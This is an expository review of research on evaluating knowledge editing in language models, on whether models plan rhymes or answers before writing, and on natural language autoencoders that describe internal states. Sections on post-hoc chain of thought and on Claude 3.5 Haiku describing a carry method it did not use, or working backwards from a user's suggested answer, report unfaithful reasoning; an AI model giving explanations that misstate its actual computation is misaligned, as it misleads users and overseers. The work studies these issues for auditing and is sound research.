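FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in added components. GRACE lost most of its score when instructions preceded the question, so its edits were tied closely to the original wording. The other four methods lost the most when the model determined where its output stopped.

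The size of each loss depends on the order of the changes. Without task instructions, FT-M still scored 100 per cent when it generated freely up to the correct length, but only 20.2 per cent when it had to stop by itself.

Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics but then repeated his name over and over, which is a failure to stop rather than a failure to learn the fact. Another began with the target answer "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", which made the answer wrong. The last row of the table therefore combines two problems. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also criticise this kind of scoring in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, because a judge may have to read up to 512 tokens of output to assess an answer that usually has fewer than five.

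### What teacher forcing gives away

Yang and colleagues illustrate the leak with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Treating each word as one token, teacher forcing goes like this:

| Supplied so far | Model's next word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| – | Beyoncé | BC |
| BC | Jean | Jean |
| BC Jean | is | and |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby |
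| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad |

Under teacher forcing, the model gets three of the five words right and scores 60 per cent. When it generates freely, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer" and scores zero. Teacher forcing gives away the answer's content, because the model only has to finish names that the evaluator has begun. It also gives away the length, because the evaluator stops after five words and doesn't count anything the model would have added.

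Longer answers widen the gap, because errors accumulate only in free generation. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the answer wrong, a model that chooses 95 per cent of tokens correctly gets a three-token answer right about 86 per cent of the time and a ten-token answer right about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

The usual test inflates scores partly by giving credit for individual tokens even when the whole answer is wrong. If a model always picks the most probable token, its free-running answer, cut to the correct length, can match the whole reference only if the model also predicted every token correctly under teacher forcing. Requiring the whole answer to match would therefore remove the advantage of the supplied tokens, but not the advantage of the supplied length. ROME matched 98.5 per cent of tokens in the usual test, but only 90.3 per cent of its freely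 generated answers matched exactly when cut to the correct length.

Under teacher forcing, a model can also get partial credit for answers it would not generate on its own. Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", for example, the model can predict "Institute of Technology" without any information about the person in the question. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 ZsRE questions. About a third of the answers it generated on its own agreed with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, it predicted 40.6 per cent of the answer tokens correctly for those questions and 37.6 per cent for the rest, so the score hardly separated the questions it could answer from those it could not.

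Editing scores therefore need to be compared with the unedited model's score. Gu and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any editing, scored 45.7 per cent on ZsRE with teacher forcing and 18.1 per cent without it. A score of 90 per cent with teacher forcing after editing is thus a gain of about 44 percentage points.

Researchers who translate brain signals into text use random noise as a control. *EEG* records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) reports that teacher forcing at least tripled the scores of systems that turn EEG recordings into sentences, and that systems trained on noise did as well as those trained on EEG. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, found the same on ZuCo, a dataset recorded while people read. With teacher forcing, a system called BELT scored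 42.0 on a measure of word overlap when given EEG and 42.2 when given noise. Without teacher forcing, it scored 15.6 and 15.5. Removing teacher forcing showed that the text was poor, but only the noise control showed that it did not depend on the signal. Zhang and colleagues then recorded two people who silently recalled the same sentences up to 16 times, and trained systems to match the meaning of a sentence instead of its words. The correlation between BELT's output vectors and those of the correct sentences was 0.167 with EEG and 0.064 with noise, which is some evidence of a weak usable signal.

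### A thousand edits in a row

In the tests above, the researchers restored the original model after each edit. In practice, a model would need one correction after another. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested all the edited facts with the realistic evaluation. Across the six methods and three models, success averaged about 9 per cent. FT-M did best, with 40.5 per cent, while ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

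This collapse also occurs outside free generation. In the usual test, ROME scored between 3.4 and 11.4 per cent after 1,000 edits. Later edits damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit five batches of 20 facts, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. GRACE preserved the answers to unrelated questions, but the model gave the new answer for at most 2.2 per cent of the edited facts.

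Newer methods cope better with long sequences. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions in the weights that should not affect the knowledge it is meant to preserve. Gu and colleagues tested it and two other recent editors on 1,000 facts from ZsRE. They also asked the models to choose between the old answer and the new one in a multiple-choice question:

| Model | With teacher forcing (%) | Free-running (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
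|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

These free-running scores are not directly comparable with those on QAEdit because the questions and scoring differ. They do show that editing many facts does not always make a model collapse. With AlphaEdit, however, the model's results on general benchmarks fell steadily as the number of edits grew into the thousands.

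With RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model often wrote the new answer but seldom chose it from a list. Gu and colleagues call this *surface compliance*. Multiple-choice labels can disrupt a model's answers, as they did in the logic experiments with Qwen models, but they probably don't explain the whole gap, because AlphaEdit scored highly. AlphaEdit's edits were still easy to override. When the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.0 per cent for the unedited model.

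### Negated questions and true-or-false statements

A model that has learned a fact should not produce statements that contradict it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as the 2026 study of locality, tested this by editing two models with nine methods, making 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also gave "English" when the prompt ended in "is not".

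They also reversed the edit, training the model to write "English" after "is not" and then testing it with "is". The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the edited word after a MEMIT edit. In the second and fourth rows, a lower score is better.

| Edit | Test | Multi-CounterFact (%) | ZsRE (%) | Wiki-Counterfact (%) | MQuAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | is | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 96.7 |
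| is | is not | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 60.0 |
| is not | is not | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 | 95.6 |
| is not | is | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 | 79.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to a word and largely ignore the words between them. This is plausible because these methods look up the new value at the end of the subject's name, and in a GPT-style model the state at that position doesn't depend on later text. The lookup key is therefore the same whether "is" or "is not" follows the name, and only later steps can take the negation into account.

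The claim that every method collapsed on every dataset is too strong, because on Wiki-Counterfact all nine methods produced the edited word after "is not" in only 4 to 8 per cent of cases when the original edit used "is". The main results also include no unedited model for comparison. Such a model might complete a negated sentence with a fact it learned in ordinary training, so some of these errors may reflect a general weakness with negation rather than a fault of editing.

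In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". On Multi-CounterFact, editing made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produce the new answer 65 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the method, but the model judged the matching statements correctly only 27 to 37 per cent of the time, rejecting most of the new facts.

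The true-or-false test would be more informative if it included false statements. As Liu and colleagues describe it, every statement contained the new answer, so a model that always replied "true" would score 100 per cent. One result suggests that this matters. On MQuAKE, Qwen edited with a method called EMMET produced only 38.2 per cent of the new answers but accepted 74.1 per cent of the statements.

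### Changes to unrelated knowledge

A good edit should also leave other facts alone, a property called *locality* or specificity. The usual test asks unrelated questions and checks the edited model's answers against a reference, often with teacher forcing. In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues instead compared the model with itself before and after editing. They took the k most probable next tokens at the end of each question and calculated

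overlap = number of tokens in both lists / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions for which the most probable next token stayed the same.

They made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT, which has a setting λ that penalises changes to unrelated knowledge. Lowering λ should reduce locality. On ZsRE, the two measures gave very different results:

| Setting | Correct tokens with teacher forcing (%) | Same top token as before editing (%) |
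|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 38.5 | 100 |
| λ = 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| λ = 15,000 (usual) | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| λ = 150 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

At the usual setting, the model's most probable next token changed for more than half of the unrelated questions, yet its score on the standard test went up. The mismatch was even clearer with RLEdit, which lowered the standard score only from 38.6 to 36.7 per cent but changed the most probable next token for all but 1.65 per cent of the questions.

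A model can begin the same answer with different first tokens. The share of unrelated answers that matched the reference word for word rose from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent at the usual setting, so editing may have taught the model to open with a short answer in the style of the dataset. The overlap measures how far editing changed the model's behaviour, but not how many unrelated facts the model lost. Counting lost facts would require comparing the meaning of complete, freely written answers before and after the edits.

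## Plans and written reasoning: whether the text follows the state

Experiments in knowledge editing test whether a model writes what researchers have put into it. A model can also compute something before writing it, such as the last word of a line of verse or the answer to a question it is about to reason through. Researchers have tried to read this content in advance and compare it with the text that follows.

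Comparing a model's internal state with its text can support three claims: that the state predicts the text, that it causes the text, and that what the model writes about its reasoning matches the computation behind the answer. Decoding tests the first claim and steering tests the second. Showing that a state causes the text doesn't establish the third, because the text it causes can still give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

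### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They split the model's internal states into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and traced which features had raised the probability of "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

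Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed these features and activated one for "green". This changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" and let the model write the whole line, and 70 per cent of the lines ended with the injected word. The rest of the line often changed to fit. For example, after a first line about moonlight, the model wrote about a meadow when they injected "green". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan.

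Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on the newer Claude Opus 4.6. They used a natural language autoencoder, which describes a state in words and rebuilds it from the description. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. They edited it by hand, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt a state from each version and subtracted the original from the edited one, which gave a difference Δ. Finally, they added this difference to the model's real state h at the line break, in a single layer:

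h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The push is Δ rescaled to the length of the state h and multiplied by α, so with α = 0.5 the push is half as long as the state.

At this strength and above, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, but fewer than 80 per cent of completions ended with either word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful roughly half of the time. One sample ended cleanly with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". In others the line continued after "mouse", once with a note in brackets that the context was meant to be humorous.

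Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so nothing in the first line favours them, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce them so often. The edit must have carried the content that the researchers wrote into the description. The disappearance of "rabbit" is weaker evidence, because any push of this size might disrupt the original ending, and the experiment had no random push for comparison. The experiment also covered only this one couplet.

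Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the failures. The plan may have more effect at a layer other than the one their tool reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the autoencoder may rebuild it imperfectly. They also tried replacing the whole state at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but Haiku 3.5 consistently produced "mouse" when they used a tool trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. This fits the layer explanation, though the two models may also plan differently.

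### Rhymes that are readable but have no effect

A linear probe can predict a rhyme from a model's state at the line break even if the model does not use that information there. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained linear probes to predict its rhyming word, which came on average about eight tokens after the line break. As a control, they trained probes to predict the word eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, and these did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

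In the largest model of each family, the probe was clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. If the state only accumulated general context, the probe's accuracy should not fall as the model gets closer to the rhyme.

For the causal test, Ma and Rui took pairs of couplets with different rhymes and copied the state at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the completions then followed the other couplet's rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the copying had almost no effect at any layer. Copying the state at the last word of the first line instead changed the rhyme in both of these models at every layer. They apparently take the rhyme information directly from that word when producing the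 rhyme, and don't use the copy of it at the line break. The comparison used only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, but the difference between the models is much larger than the uncertainty.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word redirects the rhyme in early layers, but around layer 30 this stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the separate units that carry out an attention step. When they changed only what these heads moved from the last word to the line break, 57 per cent of the completions followed the other rhyme, which was about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state.

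Two other studies found that models differ in this respect. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. One clue to the difference is a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night". In Gemma, it is active on these words and on the line break after them, but not on the break after the second line, where no rhyme is needed. The corresponding Llama feature is active on the words but not on the line break.

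A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Qwen-3 models by multiplying the activations of the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3. This changed the rhyme in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers then gave each model the line it had written under steering, without the last word, and let it finish without steering. Nearly 60 per cent of the time, the model returned to the original rhyme, so the words before the rhyme had not adapted well to the new one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the whole line often changed. The Qwen results need not conflict with those of Ma and Rui, who could also change Qwen's rhyme by patching the last word of the first line.

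### Answers encoded before the written reasoning

In a couplet, the planned word eventually appears in the text, so it can be checked. A chain of thought is harder to check because it is written as an account of how the model reached its answer. If the answer was settled beforehand, the written steps may only justify it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers settled in advance in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, checking a logical deduction, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, and judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

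Their probe read the state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the model began to reason. Its direction w was the average state before a final "yes" minus the average state before a final "no". They measured how well it predicted the answer that the model gave after reasoning. They also took 50 correct responses per task and replaced the reasoning either with an ellipsis or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were:

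| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe, AUROC | Answers changed by an ellipsis (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 75.2 | 87.0 | 1.000 | 6 | 78 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4 | 88.6 | 0.778 | 10 | 36 |
| Social acceptability | 87.0 | 86.4 | 0.998 | 0 | 14 |
| Sports | 79.6 | 87.0 | 0.961 | 10 | 42 |

Across all five models, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social acceptability but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most. The probe seems to have predicted the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers. Gemma 2 2B got 77.2 per cent of the anachronism questions right, and the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe that tracked only which answer was correct could not have scored that high.

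The probe could predict the answer well even if the model has not yet settled on it. The state at the colon encodes the question, and for an easy question that may be enough to predict where the reasoning will lead. For instance, a sentence that puts an iPhone at Iwo Jima leaves little doubt about the answer. A classifier trained only on the question text would show how much of the probe's success comes from such cues, but the study does not include one.

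The ellipsis test has a similar limitation. If a model gives the same answer without the reasoning, it did not need the reasoning, but it could have worked out the answer from the question at the last moment. This may have happened in Qwen 2.5 3B on logical deduction, where the ellipsis changed none of the 50 answers although the probe reached only 0.690. Misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers on anachronisms in every model, so the text can still override an early answer, if there is one.

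### Reasoning after a change from inside

To test whether the probe's direction, w, affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the state while the model wrote. They increased the strength α in steps of 2 up to 20 for questions correctly answered "no", and used negative values for those correctly answered "yes". For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. In every combination of model and task, w reversed more answers than the random vectors did. The random vectors often reversed nearly 50 per cent of answers too, the rate expected if a disturbed model guesses between two answers. The difference was clearest in the two largest models because random vectors affected them less.

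Cox and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5-mini, check the reasoning in cases where steering had produced a wrong answer. It judged whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In a random sample of 200 of these cases, it classified them as follows:

| Type of reasoning | Premises | Conclusion | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Follows | 47 |
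| Non-entailment | All true | Does not follow | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | Does not follow | 108 |
| Sound | All true | Follows | 5 |

In one confabulation, the steered model claimed that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and used this to defend its new answer. In one case of non-entailment, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand and then called that same statement implausible. When GPT-5-mini judged 200 cases again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

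Cox and colleagues regard confabulation as evidence that the model can still reason under steering, because it has to find premises that support the wrong answer. But fewer than a quarter of the sampled cases were confabulation. In more than half, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them. Such cases became more common as steering strength increased.

Confabulated reasoning can still show how the model reached its answer. The push might lead the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that false statement might then determine the answer. Alternatively, the push might reverse the answer directly, leaving the model to invent a reason that played no part in producing it. Cases like the limes count against the first possibility, because the answer changed even though the reasoning did not support it.

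However, the push may simply have favoured "yes" or "no" at the end, because Cox and colleagues applied it to every token after the prompt, including the final answer. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer phrase. The experiment also changed only the states after the colon, not the state at the colon that the probe had read. The rabbit-to-mouse edit is a better test of a plan in this respect, because it changed the state only at the line break, and the model then wrote the rest of the line without further changes.

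The results may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. In one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering reversed hardly more answers than random vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on what they have written.

### An explanation of a sum

Lindsey and colleagues found a simpler mismatch between a model's text and its computation. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and saw two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other worked out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they led to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

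When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The traced computation has a counterpart to adding the last digits, but not to carrying the 1. The method described is correct arithmetic and gives the right answer, so checking the answer would not reveal this mismatch.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate them separately. The model also wrote its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. The evidence that the model did not carry digits depends on the tracing, which does not capture everything in the model and could have missed a weaker path.

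In another of their examples, people could detect the mismatch without access to the internal states. The model had to multiply a cosine it could not calculate by 5, and the user said the result should be 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had computed it, but the tracing showed it working backwards from the user's number (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8). When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested result, the "computed" value changed to match. On a problem that needed the square root of 64, the model reached the correct value of 8 whatever the user suggested.

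### Coming events in a story

Claims about longer-range plans are harder to test because the text so far already makes some continuations more likely. A reader halfway through a detective story can expect someone to be unmasked without knowing the author's state of mind. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared probes with predictors given only the text.

Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. A language model then marked 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. An event could have more than one label. At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of later events from the internal state of the model that wrote the story. The text-only predictors used embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computed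 from the same part of the story.

The score is average precision, which, like AUROC, rewards ranking positive cases above negative ones. Guessing does not score 0.5 here, however, but the share of positive cases. For the next event, the averages over the three labels were:

| Model | Guessing | Best of two text-only predictors | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
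| Gemma-4-31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

The text alone accounts for 57 to 81 per cent of the probe's advantage over guessing. The probes still beat guessing at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they no longer reliably beat both text-only predictors. Without the text-only comparison, the model would have seemed to plan its story several events in advance. Even on the next event, the probes beat only predictors that use these particular embeddings, and a better text-only predictor might match them.

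Jung and colleagues also steered two of the models along the probe's direction for changes between characters, throughout the story. In OLMo, strong positive steering raised the share of such events by 17.1 percentage points, and equally strong negative steering lowered it by 24.4 points. Steering along a random direction also lowered the share, but the share was still higher with positive steering and lower with negative steering than with the random direction. Doubling the strength produced larger shifts, but 7 of the 100 positively steered stories then contained no events.

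In Gemma, where the probes scored highest, strong pushes in either direction reduced the share of these events, and much of the text became incoherent. The OLMo result shows that the direction can change what kind of story the model writes, but not that the state at the end of one event determines the next, because the push acted on every token.

### Paths that the model did not choose

A claim about an action that a model considered and rejected can't be checked against its text, because the action never appears there. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for such alternatives in Gemma-4-31B. Each prompt described a small network of states with two possible first moves, A and B, which led along separate branches to different rewards. The model had to answer with the letter of the better move. Just before the model answered, Sion used a probe to predict which of six candidates was the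 second state on the branch the model was about to reject.

Sion tested the probe on pairs of networks that had the same best move but differed in the rejected branch. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified the right state in both networks. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs, while independent guessing would score 1 in 36, or 0.028. A baseline that used seven simple features of the prompt and the model's choice of letter, but no internal states, scored 0.195. The probe failed the criterion for success that Sion had set in advance.

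We can learn little about the model from this failure, because the probe was too weak. It compared the model's internal state with a fixed vector for each candidate's label, and with these vectors it could not identify even the states named in the prompt. When Sion replaced the vectors with the model's internal states from the places where it read the labels, the score rose to 0.688. But the higher score was no better as evidence of a rejected path, because only two states lay at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A decoder could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other, and a control that did this scored 0.818.

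Sion then redesigned the task so that elimination could not work. The rejected branch split into two paths, only one of which led to a reward. The rewarded path differed between the two networks in a pair. The prompt gave the labels before the rules that differed, so the model's states at the labels were identical in both networks. A decoder that used only these states and the chosen letter would give the same answer for both networks and be right exactly half the time.

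On these pairs, a new probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.18). This time the probe had passed two checks. It identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with 88.6 per cent accuracy, and how that branch continued with 75.6 per cent accuracy. The result is therefore more informative than the first failure, but Sion treats it as exploratory and does not conclude that the model lacks information about the rejected path.

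When the differing rules came before the labels, so that the states at the labels could already reflect the rules, the probe identified the rejected continuation 70.3 per cent of the time. It needed both the label states and the state before the answer, and a decoder using the label states without the state before the answer did no better than chance. This does not show that the model had explored the rejected path. The prompt described that path, and a decoder that combines traces of the description can recover the path even if the model never explored it.

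## Written descriptions of internal states that reconstruct well and say false things

A probe detects only the property its builder chose in advance, such as which state lies on a rejected branch. A natural language autoencoder, the tool used for the rabbit-to-mouse edit, describes a state in a few short paragraphs without being given a property to look for. Its reconstruction score is a poor guide to whether the description is true. In a summer 2026 experiment, two autoencoders for the same model explained 0.70 and 0.68 of the variance in its states, but an AI judge rated 7.6 per cent of one's claims plausible and 0.7 per cent of the other's.

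### How the autoencoder learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who published the method at Anthropic in May 2026, build each autoencoder from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy becomes the *activation verbalizer*. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector should go. The researchers replace the placeholder's token vector with the rescaled internal state, and the verbalizer then writes its description token by token. It never receives the text the original model was processing.

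The other copy becomes the *activation reconstructor*. It keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the state. It reads the description, then applies a learned linear map plus a constant to its own state at the last token to estimate the original vector.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a late-layer state in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to name the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with the last feature describing the very end of the passage. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's description from the state, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the description. Claude saw only the text, so its descriptions are guesses about what the state contains.

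Reinforcement learning follows. For each state h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions z, and each earns the reward

r(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from z. Training makes the descriptions with the higher rewards more probable. In the same step, ordinary regression improves the reconstructor on the descriptions just written. The reward does not require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to the style of the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

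Together, the pair minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained share of the variance, so higher is better. If guessing the mean every time gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

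### What a good reconstruction proves

Suppose a model reads only recipes, court rulings and football reports, and its state depends only on which of the three it is reading. A verbalizer writes "a wedding in Paris" for every recipe, "a flood in Peru" for every ruling and "a lost dog" for every football report. The reconstructor learns which state goes with each phrase and rebuilds every state exactly, so the FVE is 1 even though every description is false. A high FVE shows that the text holds enough information for this reconstructor to pick out the state, but someone who read it as plain English might learn nothing true from it.

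Rewording the descriptions should break a private code of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Their reconstructors evidently rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the ordinary meaning of a false statement can also help with reconstruction. If the text is a bread recipe and the description mentions an onion soup recipe, the error survives translation into French and still lets the reconstructor produce roughly the right internal state.

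Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an internal state and explaining what it does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The mention of the words identifies the state. The claim about softening bad news is meant to explain what the state does, but it is rewarded only if its wording brings the reconstructed vector closer to the original. A false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lose reward only if its wording made the reconstruction worse. Only a steering test could distinguish between the two explanations.

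### Starting from false descriptions

If the reward does so little to make the descriptions true, much of their final content may come from Claude's guesses in the warm start. The summer experiment tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, changing only the warm-start descriptions.

In one test, researchers ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 of about 780 steps. In another test, Claude worked affectionate metaphors about Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 steps, 9 per cent of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 per cent did.

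These are encouraging results, but they concern additions that are useless for reconstruction. A sentence that is the same for every state cannot help to tell states apart. A false claim that varies with the text can help, as the wedding in Paris did. For the third test, Claude wrote deliberately implausible descriptions of each passage. Claude Opus 4.8 later split the verbalizers' output for 1,000 new texts into claims and judged each one:

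| Measurement | Plausible start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's own descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but not in plausibility. It also made the normally trained verbalizer's descriptions less plausible.

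The last paragraph of each description, which covers the final token, partly explains why false descriptions can reconstruct well. Even when instructed to invent things, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two barely affects it. An autoencoder trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. A few correct words about the end of the text can therefore account for most of the score, even if the rest of the description is wrong.

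The experiment used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's own setup. A single AI judge assessed the claims and could compare them only with the text. A different judge might well have given other percentages, but the choice of judge is less likely to explain the difference between the two columns, since the same judge assessed both.

### How many of the claims are false

The Claude autoencoders do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims about the input text in descriptions from their Opus 4.6 autoencoder. According to the researchers who ran the Carthage tests, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme held up, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description named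 a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

The Opus autoencoder had a lower FVE than the Qwen autoencoder (0.61 versus 0.70), but its claims were far more plausible. Anyone who chose between them by FVE would have picked the one with less truthful claims. This is not a controlled comparison, however, because the two differ in the model, the texts and the judge.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced two measures for a more uniform comparison. *Assertion risk* is the share of a description's claims that the source text contradicts or fails to support. *Confabulated token coverage* is the share of its tokens that those claims take up. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, assertion risk ranged from 76.3 to 92.6 per cent and coverage from 55.4 to 74.8 per cent. In one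 case the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained three other names.

The same descriptions carried plenty of information. Given only the description, another language model picked the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates at least 96.6 per cent of the time for each of the four. It also answered questions about properties such as topic, tense and sentiment with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. To check that the descriptions captured more than the general subject, Lek and colleagues used pairs of texts like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentioned only a loan would fit both equally well, but on average the right description made the right answer more likely, and in their own training runs the effect was stronger after a few hundred steps.

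It is unclear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders. When Lek and colleagues repeated the recipe on three open models, an index that combined assertion risk with faults in the writing rose as the FVE rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this does not prove that better reconstruction causes false claims. It does contradict the expectation that better reconstruction would remove them.

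All these figures concern the input text. The text might not support a correct statement about what the model intends to write next, and a false one might go unnoticed. Auditors most want to read claims of this kind, but nobody has known answers to check them against.

### The effect of one false claim

An average over whole descriptions could hide that a reconstructor responds well to individual claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited version into vectors, and the version whose vector was closer to the real state won the comparison.

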